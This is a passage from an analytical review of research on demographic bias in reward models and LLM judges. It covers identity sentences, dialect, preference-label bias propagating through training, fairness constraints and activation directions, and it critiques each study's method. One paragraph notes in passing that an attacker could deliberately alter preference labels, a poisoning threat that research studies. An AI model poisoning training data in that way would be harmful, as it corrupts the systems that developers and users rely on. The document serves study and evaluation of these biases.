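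They trained their own reward models on public preference data. Most of it came from Reddit forums where people ask for advice, and the numbers of upvotes showed which of two comments readers preferred. For each question $q$ and answer $a$ in a dataset $D$, let $M$ be 1 if the model prefers the copy that opens with sentence $p_1$, and 0 if it prefers the copy that opens with $p_2$. The win rate and its deviation from one half are

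$$w(p_1,p_2)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}M(q,\;p_1+a,\;p_2+a),\qquad \omega=w-0.5.$$

A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal-advice forum scored the "woman" copy higher than the "man" copy in about 90% of pairs, a deviation of 0.40 from an even win rate of 0.50. The table gives other results for the same model.

| First copy opens with | Second copy opens with | Deviation | First copy preferred |
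|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 0.405 | 90.5% |
| "I am a woman." | no added sentence | 0.488 | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | no added sentence | 0.430 | 93.0% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 0.294 | 79.4% |
| "I am hispanic." | "I am white." | 0.234 | 73.4% |

A win rate counts which copy scored higher and ignores the margin. Since the copies are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus could win every time. A second measure shows whether the bonus is large enough to outweigh a real difference in quality. It puts $p_1$ before the answer that people preferred and $p_2$ before the other, and compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the original answers:

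$$\alpha(p_1,p_2)=\text{acc}(p_1,p_2)-\text{acc}(\text{none},\text{none}).$$

The legal-advice model's original accuracy was 79%.

| Preferred answer opens with | Other answer opens with | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 points |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 points |
| no added sentence | "I am a woman." | −18.0 points |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 points |

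The sentence raised the score of whichever answer had it, often by enough to reverse the verdict. Accuracy barely changed when both answers had it, so the sentence did not impair the model's ability to compare them. For a human resources forum, putting "man" on the better answer and "woman" on the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, below chance.

The researchers built on seven language models, all from 2023 or earlier. However, the newer reward models in JudgeBiasBench also reversed correct verdicts when an irrelevant attribute changed.

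### Why the researchers blame the preference data

The bonus could have come from the underlying language model or from the preference data. To find out which, Kumar and colleagues prompted the original language models, before any reward training, to pick the better copy. Each model had its own pattern of preferences. Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", for instance, while Falcon 7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the models' preferences became much more alike. All of them preferred "woman" to "man", and they generally ranked "black" above "hispanic" and "hispanic" above "white".

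Training the same base models on different data could reverse their preferences, which is good evidence that the data determined the direction of the bias. Reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about chatbot answers scored text higher with no added sentence than with either gender sentence. The results for race were noisier, but "white" tended to score higher than "black".

The experiments do not identify what in the data caused this. On an advice forum, a comment that begins with a personal statement may come from someone with relevant experience, so readers may upvote such comments more. That could explain why adding any identity sentence beat adding none on the Reddit data, but it doesn't explain why "woman" beat "man". The results also don't show that Reddit users favour women in general.

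To reduce the bias, the researchers made three copies of each training pair, added randomly chosen identity sentences to the answers and kept the original human choice. The sentences then appeared about as often on better answers as on worse ones, so they no longer helped predict the choice. In a Llama 2 7B reward model, this greatly reduced the changes in accuracy and brought the preference between "woman" and "man" close to zero, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The resulting model strongly preferred answers without an identity sentence, whereas reward models trained on the original Reddit data had preferred those least. Training with sentences about race also reduced the effect of gender sentences, but less than training with gender sentences did.

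This repair assumes that the writer's identity never makes an answer better or worse. It also leaves the raters' opinions about the content unchanged. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the views that reward models favour on controversial topics with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to reflect a particular group's preferences was not enough to correct this.

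### African American English

Dialect affects an entire answer, so it is harder to remove than an added sentence. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. Software translated the prompts and both answers into African American English (AAE) by applying grammar and spelling rules.

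Every model was less accurate on the AAE versions. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, or about 74 more wrong verdicts, and was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly preferred the refusal in the mainstream English version but preferred the answer that gave the PIN in the AAE version.

The researchers also compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. They reported the average difference as an effect size in standard deviations, which is positive when mainstream English scored higher. On the machine-translated RewardBench texts, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in AAE with a mainstream version, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed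 no significant difference. The table shows five of the models.

| Reward model | Accuracy change in AAE | Effect size, machine-translated | Effect size, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | −7 points | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| InternLM2 20B | −4 points | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | −2 points (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | −5 points | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −5 points | 0.47 | −0.65 |

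RM-Mistral had the strongest preference for mainstream English on the translated texts but one of the smallest drops in accuracy. This is possible because a fixed penalty for AAE cancels out when both answers are in AAE. The accuracy test therefore detects misjudgments of content but not a fixed penalty for the dialect itself, which the comparison between dialects detects.

The conflicting results on the two sets of pairs cast doubt on what the dialect comparison measures. The translation software changes spelling to reflect pronunciation, and reviewers who spoke AAE rated its output 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. One translated answer contains the word "uploat", which a reward model could penalise as a typing error. The human-written texts are more natural, but they are tweets and transcribed speech with no prompt, and reward models learn to score answers to prompts. Neither set shows how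 a reward model would treat a chatbot answer written by an AAE speaker.

The researchers also varied the dialect of the answer while keeping the prompt the same. All 17 models scored answers in mainstream English higher even when the prompt was in AAE, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. This test used the same translation software, so artificial spelling may explain part of the result. Some AAE speakers also may not want replies in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English.

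*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared how AAE and random misspellings affect language models solving reasoning problems, which helps to separate dialect from noise. AAE lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while misspellings, odd capitals and translation into other languages each lowered it by at most 1.2. Noise alone therefore probably does not explain the language models' errors, but Elle did not run the same check on reward models.

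### Comparing scores across prompts

For reward models, Elle wrote each reasoning problem in both dialects, paired both versions with the same correct answer and subtracted one score from the other:

$$\Delta r=r(x_{\text{mainstream}},y)-r(x_{\text{AAE}},y).$$

The study tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Which dialect scored higher depended on the task. Averaged over the models, scores for algorithm problems were 0.43 higher in mainstream English than in African American English (AAE). Scores for planning problems were 0.14 higher in AAE, and those for logic problems were 0.08 higher. The difference for maths was not significant. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

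These numbers come from comparing different prompts, so they may have no effect on training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley-Terry training does not put rewards for different prompts on a common scale. The change of sign is therefore weak evidence that training with reward models would make a language model favour one dialect for algorithms and the other for planning.

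A second experiment by Elle used a fixed prompt asking for "the greatest thing" in one word, and scored word fragments that occurred in only one dialect's texts. Fragments from dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than those from mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". However, the words differ in meaning as well as dialect.

The same problem affects a benchmark that treats academic fields as social groups. Song and colleagues collected the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and quantitative biology. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a given title, and the paper's real abstract was the answer. Eight reward models scored the answers, and for each model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different average scores.

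The benchmark counts such differences as unfair because it assumes that the abstracts are equally good. Experts wrote them all, which suggests high quality but not equal quality. An abstract can also summarise its paper well and still be a poor answer to the prompt, which contains only the title. Fields with more descriptive titles may therefore score higher, and so may fields whose abstracts are a length that reward models favour. Song and colleagues found that five reward models ranked the fields much as Nemotron-4 340B did, with correlations above 0.8, which they suggest reflects a systemic bias. Real differences between the abstracts could also produce this agreement.

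To compare models with different scales, the researchers divided the largest gap between fields by the overall average score:

$$\text{normalised gap}=\frac{\max_g \bar r_g-\min_g \bar r_g}{\bar r}.$$

Here $\bar r_g$ is the average score for field $g$. Suppose the field averages run from 0 to 2, with an overall average of 1. The normalised gap is then 200%. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 18%, and subtracting 2 from every original score makes it −200%, although the model's preferences are the same in all three cases. The measure becomes unstable when the overall average is close to zero compared with the gap. This may explain the published values of 262.89% for one Tulu model and −111.52% for FsfairX.

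It also undermines the claim that the best reward models are the fairest. Nemotron-4 340B and ArmoRM, the top two models on RewardBench at the time, had the smallest normalised gaps, at 12% and 10%. But the researchers also reported F-statistics, which compare variation between fields with variation within them and do not change when a constant is added to every score. These imply that field accounts for about 3% of the variation in ArmoRM's scores and 16% in Nemotron's. By that measure, Nemotron is the second least fair of the eight models.

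A more informative test would measure how often each reward model prefers a good abstract to a bad one for the same title, then compare that accuracy between fields. Across fields, the test would not require a common scale or equal quality, but the choices would have to be equally difficult.

### From the reward model to the trained model

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that bias in preference labels passes on. In *From Constitutions to Control*, they added a known amount of gender bias to the labels. A language model read about a person and recommended one of two jobs, one in an occupation where women hold at least 90% of positions and one where they hold at most 10%. The researchers gave each person a female name in one version and a male name in another.

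They started with 400 preferences between recommendations. Where the preferred answer went against the gender stereotype, they reversed the preference with probability $q$. If a share $s$ of the preferences matched the stereotype at first, the expected share afterwards was

$$s+q(1-s).$$

For example, the share rises to 73% when $s=0.55$ and $q=0.4$. The researchers trained five ordinary reward models on the altered labels. Each reward model then chose the better of two recommendations for each of 2,000 new prompts, and they trained a language model to imitate the chosen recommendations.

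As the bias in the labels increased, the trained versions of GPT-OSS 20B recommended stereotyped jobs more often. They also recommended stereotyped films more often, although the biased labels concerned only jobs. Results for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B were similar. Because the researchers changed only the labels, this is good evidence that the biased labels caused the stereotyped recommendations to increase. An attacker could alter labels in the same way, and research on poisoned preference data examines this threat.

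The experiment differs from ordinary practice because its strongest doses made every preference match the stereotype, and because the language models learned by imitating selected answers instead of through reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained only one model for each setting, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

Demir and colleagues used reinforcement learning with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, without adding any bias. They first checked how the reward model scored identical answers when only the person in the prompt changed. Scores were higher with a white person than with a Black person in 69% of comparisons, and higher with a man than with a woman in 74%. The size of the difference depended on which prompt the answer came from.

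| Answer written for | Increase when the prompt changes from Black to white, or from female to male |
|---|---|
| white person | 0.331 |
| Black person | 0.153 |
| man | 0.379 |
| woman | 0.088 |

The average increase for gender, about 0.23, applies to answers in general, so it has no effect on training. However, answers written for men gained more from the male prompt than answers written for women did. The bonus for matching an answer to the gender in the prompt is half the difference between these gains, or about 0.15. The corresponding bonus for race is 0.09. The answers in this test contained no gendered or racial words that the researchers' word-swapping rules would change, so the reward model must have responded to other differences in content or style.

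The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen3 4B, with a common method called GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and converts each reward $r_i$ into

$$z_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for that group. This removes any amount added to all the answers to a prompt, but it preserves the bonus for tailoring answers to the person's gender or race.

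Training made the answers more helpful and more biased. The ordinary GRPO model had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people. Three LLM judges also gave its answers the lowest scores for treating people consistently, on all four criteria. After training, the model wrote different answers for different groups, and the reward model preferred each answer when the prompt named the group it was written for.

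The study did not include an unbiased reward model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the reward model's bias. The starting model had learned from prompts that mentioned no people, and it was consistent but unhelpful. Almost any training that taught it to answer more fully might have made its answers differ more between groups. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT and users' names, harmful stereotyping was lower after reinforcement learning. The effect evidently depends on the starting model and the rewards.

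### Fairer rewards

One remedy in Demir and colleagues changes the rewards during training. Let $x$ be a prompt about a woman and $x'$ the same prompt about a man, with answers $y$ and $y'$. A set of rules, $\tau$, swaps gendered words in an answer, so that "he" becomes "she". The method penalises

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

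Each bracket compares answers under the same prompt, which avoids the problem of scale. The penalty is zero if the answers to both prompts differ only in gendered words. LLM judges rated the method's answers the most consistent, and it earned about as much reward as ordinary GRPO. It slowed but did not prevent the growth of bias.

A simpler method averaged each answer's rewards under the two prompts, but this can favor an answer that scores much higher for one group. An answer that scores 10 for one group and 2 for the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 for both. Models trained this way added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender.

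Gaebler and colleagues instead restricted what the reward model could learn by having it add up scores for 89 described behaviours, such as overstating certainty. One score measures whether an answer changes when the prompt no longer reveals the person's group, but none records which group benefits. The reward model therefore had no direct way to learn that women should get jobs that women usually hold. Language models trained with it became hardly more stereotyped as the bias in the labels increased. The comparison with ordinary reward models was not quite equal, because those learned from all 400 biased job preferences, while the restricted model learned from 200 of them together with unaltered preferences from other tasks. The unaltered data may have diluted the bias.

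Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness constraint to the Bradley-Terry loss. In one version, the average probability that the reward model gives to the human choice must be nearly equal across groups:

$$q_g=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1))\mid g\big],\qquad |q_A-q_B|\le\gamma.$$

Here $y_0$ is the chosen answer, $y_1$ is the rejected one, and $\gamma$ is the largest gap allowed. The researchers also present a theorem that a language model trained on the constrained reward is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error term.

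The guarantee a fairness constraint provides depends on how it defines fairness. Suppose raters prefer answers that recommend nursing to women and surgery to men, and the reward model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 for both groups. The two groups have the same average, so the constraint is satisfied, but a language model trained on these rewards would still learn the stereotype.

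Choi and colleagues used their reward models to choose among answers but did not train a language model on the rewards, so the experiments did not test whether fairness carries over through reinforcement learning. On BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social stereotypes, the bias score of Gemma 2 2B on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, with almost no change in accuracy. But the score of 14.7 came from the original language model, not from a reward model trained on the same data without the fairness constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the constraint.

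## Group bias in language models used as judges

An LLM judge works from written instructions, so a developer can tell it to ignore who wrote an answer, or to grade as a member of a particular group would. Researchers have used two kinds of test to find out whether such judges treat groups fairly. Some researchers check whether an identity cue in the judged text changes the verdict. Others compare the judge's ratings with those of different groups of people on questions where people disagree, such as how offensive a joke is. A judge can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, it may give a joke the same rating regardless of who tells it, but its ratings may still be closer to those of white readers than to those of Black readers.

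### Identity sentences on the better answer

In 2024, Chen, Chen and colleagues compared biases in human and LLM judges, including gender bias, in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*. The same year, Ye, Wang and colleagues introduced CALM, a framework that checks whether a judge's verdict stays the same after an irrelevant change. Zhou and colleagues object that a judge that picks the wrong answer both before and after the change would look perfectly robust.

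The researchers built JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For each type of bias, they drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset. For the gender and race tests, they put an identity sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." before the better answer and left the worse answer unchanged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the altered pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which it agreed with the human ranking. This left 327 pairs for gender and 297 for race.

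Let $y_i$ be the human preference for pair $i$, and let $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}'_i$ be the judge's choices without and with the identity sentence. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the share of correct verdicts that the sentence overturns:

$$\text{BSR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i\ \text{and}\ \hat{y}'_i\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i]}.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, judged about 310 of the 327 gender pairs correctly. With the identity sentence, it got about 32 of those 310 wrong, or 10.3%. The table gives results for 8 of the 18 judges.

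| Judge | Type | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted language model | 8.9% | 13.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted language model | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | prompted language model | 16.3% | 21.7% |
| o4-mini | prompted language model | 18.9% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | prompted language model | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| JudgeLM 7B | language model trained to judge | 27.3% | 40.4% |
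| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | reward model | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | reward model | 33.5% | 55.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes judges more robust, which fits their overall results across all 12 types of bias. The evidence is weaker for identity bias, where o4-mini, a reasoning model, did no better than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They also conclude that reward models are especially vulnerable to identity cues. On average, the sentences overturned 26% of reward models' correct verdicts for gender and 32% for race, compared with 18% and 24% for the other judges. But all seven reward models have about 8 billion parameters, while several of the other judges are far larger. The six other judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters averaged 22% and 29%, so size may explain at least half of the difference.

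Gemini's filtering probably made the pairs easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 95% of the gender pairs correctly before the change, but only 74% to 80% of the pairs in the three sets that Gemini did not filter. The filter also removed any pair where the identity sentence affected Gemini's judgment, so judges with biases similar to Gemini's may look fairer than they are.

### The missing neutral sentence

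Because an out-of-place "I am a woman." may make an answer slightly worse, some of the overturned verdicts may have nothing to do with gender. To find out how many, researchers could add an equally irrelevant sentence that names no group, such as "I am a person.", and subtract its effect:

$$\text{identity effect}=\text{BSR}_{\text{identity}}-\text{BSR}_{\text{neutral}}.$$

If the neutral sentence overturned 17% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, gender would account for only about 2 of the model's 19 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues report no such control. They also give only one rate for gender and one for race, so the results don't show which genders or races fare worse.

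Some evidence suggests that the content of the sentence matters. For 16 of the 18 judges, sentences stating race overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than sentences stating gender did, although both are irrelevant. But the two tests used different pairs, and a statement of race may be more out of place than a statement of gender.

The design can also miss bias in favour of a group. One of Kumar and colleagues' reward models almost always preferred an answer with "I am a woman." to the same answer without it. JudgeBiasBench would give that model a rate near zero, because the sentence would raise the score of an answer the model already preferred.

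Two doctoral students checked 100 altered pairs and found that 97% kept their original order of quality. However, their sample covered only the seven types of bias that required rewriting an answer, and it included no identity pairs.

### Training judges to resist irrelevant features

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to be less biased. They had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers with a prominent irrelevant feature, such as great length, a confident tone or an identity cue. LLM judges then learned through GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. Reward models learned by lowering the loss

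$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}},$$

where $s^+$ is the score of the better answer, $s^-$ the score of the original worse answer and $\tilde{s}_i$ the scores of the extra wrong answers. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the loss. The loss falls as the better answer outscores all the others.

The table compares this method with training on ordinary preference data. The rates combine all types of bias that apply to each kind of judge.

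| Judge | BSR, ordinary data | BSR, new method | Accuracy on unaltered pairs, new method | Accuracy on altered pairs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, LLM judge | 20.7% | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra answers. A Qwen2.5 reward model trained on them with a more conventional loss reached 14.4%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by one to three percentage points.

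The overall rates don't show whether gender and race bias fell, because identity pairs make up only 14% of the test for LLM judges and 21% for reward models. Identity bias may even have increased, because the identity cue always appeared on a wrong answer in training but appears on the better one in the test. A judge that learned to treat identity sentences as a sign of a bad answer would do well in training and badly on the gender and race tests. The same kind of shortcut would help with features such as length, which appear on the worse answer in both training and testing.

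The accuracy figures suggest that the judges learned such shortcuts. A judge that ignored irrelevant features should be about equally accurate with and without them, but all three were at least five points more accurate on the altered pairs. Gemini's filtering could explain part of this difference, since it selected altered pairs that a strong judge got right.

### Lower scores and robustness

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the newer judges GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with GPT-4o and three small models trained to judge. Each judge scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10. For each of 50 questions, GPT-4o had rewritten a good answer in 11 ways, each meant to trigger a different bias. One version contained a gender cue, and another contained a different demographic cue.

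Almost every kind of altered answer received a lower average score than the originals, which the researchers interpret as robustness. That interpretation makes sense for factual errors, which lowered GPT-5.1's average from 9.20 to 3.38 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22, but not for identity cues, where a lower score could itself be a sign of bias. Each question also had only one gender version, so the test can't be used to compare the treatment of women and men.

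### A direction inside the judge

Changing the text and observing how the score changes reveals little about how a judge reaches a biased verdict. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined judges' activations, the numbers each layer of a language model computes as it processes text. They collected answers to 4,500 questions and made changes that should not affect the score, such as adding a note that most reviewers had liked the answer.

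The identity test added a note about the author. In the published example, the note was "provided by an LGBTQ+ advocate" in one version and "provided by a known extremist" in the other. The test therefore concerns an author's views and reputation more than race or gender.

Llama 3.1 8B gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. The table shows how four kinds of note changed this average.

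| Note added to the answer | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Author from a negatively perceived group, such as extremists | −0.94 |
| Author from a positively perceived group, such as LGBTQ+ advocates | −0.19 |
| Most reviewers rated the answer highly | −0.46 |
| The answer has been carefully revised | +0.77 |

The note about a positively perceived group lowered scores slightly, which might indicate a bias against LGBTQ+ people. But the favourable note about reviewers lowered them more, so some notes may lower this judge's scores for other reasons. A neutral note about the author would help distinguish these explanations. The note about a negatively perceived group had its largest effect, about two points, on questions from BBQ, the test of social stereotypes.

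Graduate students who compared answers with and without the author notes rated them as equally good. But the students could see that the two answers were otherwise identical, while the judge was given only one at a time.

To find a bias in the activations, Xu and colleagues recorded the list of numbers $h$ in each layer just before the judge gave its score. They subtracted the numbers for the original answer from those for the altered one:

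$$\Delta h=h(x_{\text{altered}})-h(x_{\text{original}}).$$

For each type of bias, they summarised these differences as a single direction, $v$, using only pairs whose scores had changed by at least two points. They then changed the activations directly while the judge was working:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

When $\alpha$ was positive, the judge scored unaltered answers as if they contained the biasing feature. When $\alpha$ was negative, it scored altered answers almost as it had scored the originals. Moving the activations equally far in a random direction had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction therefore influences the score and isn't merely correlated with biased scores. The directions for different biases also overlap. Using the direction for a different bias had less than half the effect of using the matching direction, but several times the effect of using a random one.

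These experiments covered three types of unfavourable cue, so they do not establish the result for every bias. The method resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' removal of a gender direction from word embeddings, and it may have a similar problem. Xu and colleagues estimate that each type of bias occupies three to five directions, so removing one could leave much of the bias in place. They present the intervention as an experiment on causes, not as a method for correcting judges.

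A more immediate use is finding doubtful verdicts. On three sets of questions that were not in its training data, a simple program that read the judge's activations ranked a fairly scored answer above one with an unfairly lowered score 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so 63% of the time. The method requires access to the judge's activations, which companies usually do not provide when they offer a model only as an online service.

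### Searching for biases nobody has named

Researchers usually begin with a bias they already suspect. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) automated the search for others. Their system uses a second language model, the teacher, to find weaknesses in a judge:

1. The teacher takes pairs of answers and rewrites each worse answer to exploit a bias from a starting list, such as a preference for long answers.
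2. The judge chooses between the answers and explains its choice. When it is wrong, the system asks it to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases, merges duplicates and removes any that are already on the list.
4. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set to exploit each new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

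After up to four rounds, the system had found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small and medium-sized judges. One was a preference for new or unusual information. However, the threshold for counting a bias was very low. For Qwen3 8B, one accepted bias raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, but the error rate on the unaltered answers varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round. "Stereotype bias" was also accepted, with an error rate of 37.5%, which is about five more wrong verdicts out of 620.

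Lai and colleagues then ran one round with a starting list of five social biases: gender stereotypes, racial stereotypes, pronouns, names and culture. In three judges, the search found mostly preferences for features such as length, detail and complexity, and almost no social biases. The researchers take this as a sign that social biases largely do not affect these judges.

The design can't support that conclusion. The system removes any bias already on its list, so it could not have reported the five social biases it started with. The test set, JudgeBench, also covers general knowledge, logic, maths and programming, where a person's group rarely matters. In JudgeBiasBench, sentences about gender overturned 22% of correct verdicts by Qwen2.5 7B, one of the same three judges, and sentences about race overturned 29%. Those rates may include a penalty for irrelevant sentences, but they are reason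 enough to test for identity bias directly.

### Whose ratings the judge reproduces

When people disagree about whether a comment is offensive, there may be no correct verdict that an identity cue could change. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) therefore compared judges' ratings with those of different groups of people. The human ratings came from 971 people who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of work emails on a five-point scale. The judges were 23 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

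The researchers compared the probability that a judge gave to each of the five ratings with the share of a group that chose that rating, because an average can hide disagreement. In one example, four men and four women rated an angry comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. On a scale from 0 to 1, both groups averaged 0.375, but the men chose middling ratings while most of the women chose one extreme or the other. The table shows their ratings and those of Llama 3.1 70B, from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive).

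| Rater | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Judge, told nothing about a group | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Judge, told to answer as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Judge, told to answer as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much probability one would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of ratings into the other. If $p_j$ is the judge's probability for rating $j$ and $q_j$ the group's share, the distance and the resulting similarity score $s$ are

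$$\text{EMD}(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big|\sum_{j\le k}p_j-\sum_{j\le k}q_j\Big|,\qquad s=1-\frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{4}.$$

The score $s$ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if all the ratings are at opposite ends of the scale. When the judge answers as a man, its running totals from A to D are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99, and the men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The differences add up to 0.35, so $s$ is about 0.91, up from 0.76 when the judge was told nothing about a group. For women, the score rises only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the judge goes from rating the comment quite offensive to rating it almost certainly inoffensive.

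When given no instruction about groups, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned models agreed more with white annotators than with Black or Asian annotators. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests. The average gap in $s$ between white and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. Multiplying by 4 converts these gaps back to distances, so the larger gap is equivalent to moving 36% of the ratings by one step.

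Across the three tasks, every model matched annotators with a college degree better than those with less education. The models' match with men and with women differed by less than 0.01. Base models generally came closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models came closest to the youngest.

The score can favour groups with more annotators. Suppose half of a group would choose B and half C, and a judge predicts exactly that. With only one annotator, the recorded ratings are all B or all C, and the judge scores 0.875. With two annotators, the ratings match the prediction half the time, and the judge averages about 0.94. The judge is equally good in both cases, but the scores differ by 0.06, as much as some of the gaps between racial groups. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of annotators. The gaps shrank, but the order of the groups held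 for the instruction-tuned models and most of the base models, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

These models are small and medium-sized, but Occhipinti and colleagues cite similar findings by Schäfer and colleagues (2025) for two commercial models. The commercial models' judgments were also furthest from those of Black annotators and showed no difference by gender.

### Telling the judge to answer as someone else

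A developer who wants to know how Black readers would rate a comment might tell the judge to answer as a Black person. To test whether this works, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the judge's similarity to the group with and without the instruction:

$$\Delta s=s(p_{\text{told}},q)-s(p_{\text{not told}},q).$$

A positive value means that the instruction moved the judge closer to the group. This happened for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the instruction helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five.

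The instruction affected groups differently, which an average over all groups does not show. It moved instruction-tuned judges slightly closer to white people and men but further from Black people, Asian people and women. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where similarity to Black annotators fell by 0.074 and similarity to Asian annotators and to women fell by 0.035. More detailed descriptions did not help. Telling the judge to answer as a Black woman reduced its similarity to Black women by 0.087, the largest effect in the study.

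To find out why, the researchers compared two quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. One is how far each group's average offensiveness rating differs from everyone's average. The other is how far the instruction moved the instruction-tuned judges' average rating.

| Group | Group's actual difference | Change in the judges' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
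| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated comments as almost exactly as offensive as annotators overall did, but language model judges rated them as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. Black annotators did find the comments more offensive than average, but the judges exaggerated the difference by about half. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that telling a judge to answer as a member of a group evokes a stereotype of how the group reacts instead of the group's actual opinions.

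The results for women support this explanation well. For Black annotators, the judges' starting point also matters. Suppose the average rating is 0.50 among all annotators and 0.55 among Black annotators, and the judge already gives 0.60. Any increase then moves the judge's ratings further from those of Black annotators, even though Black annotators give higher ratings than average. Across judges and groups, the more the instruction raised offensiveness ratings, the more similarity fell (correlation of −0.93).

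The opposite happened with politeness. Without an instruction to answer as a member of a group, the judges' average rating was 0.38, well below the human average of 0.58, so an instruction that raised their ratings usually brought them closer to the group's. This did not require any information about the group's opinions. Asian annotators rated the emails as less polite than the average annotator did, but the judges rated them as more polite when told to answer as an Asian person. Only 5 of the 11 group descriptions moved the judges' ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the human average.

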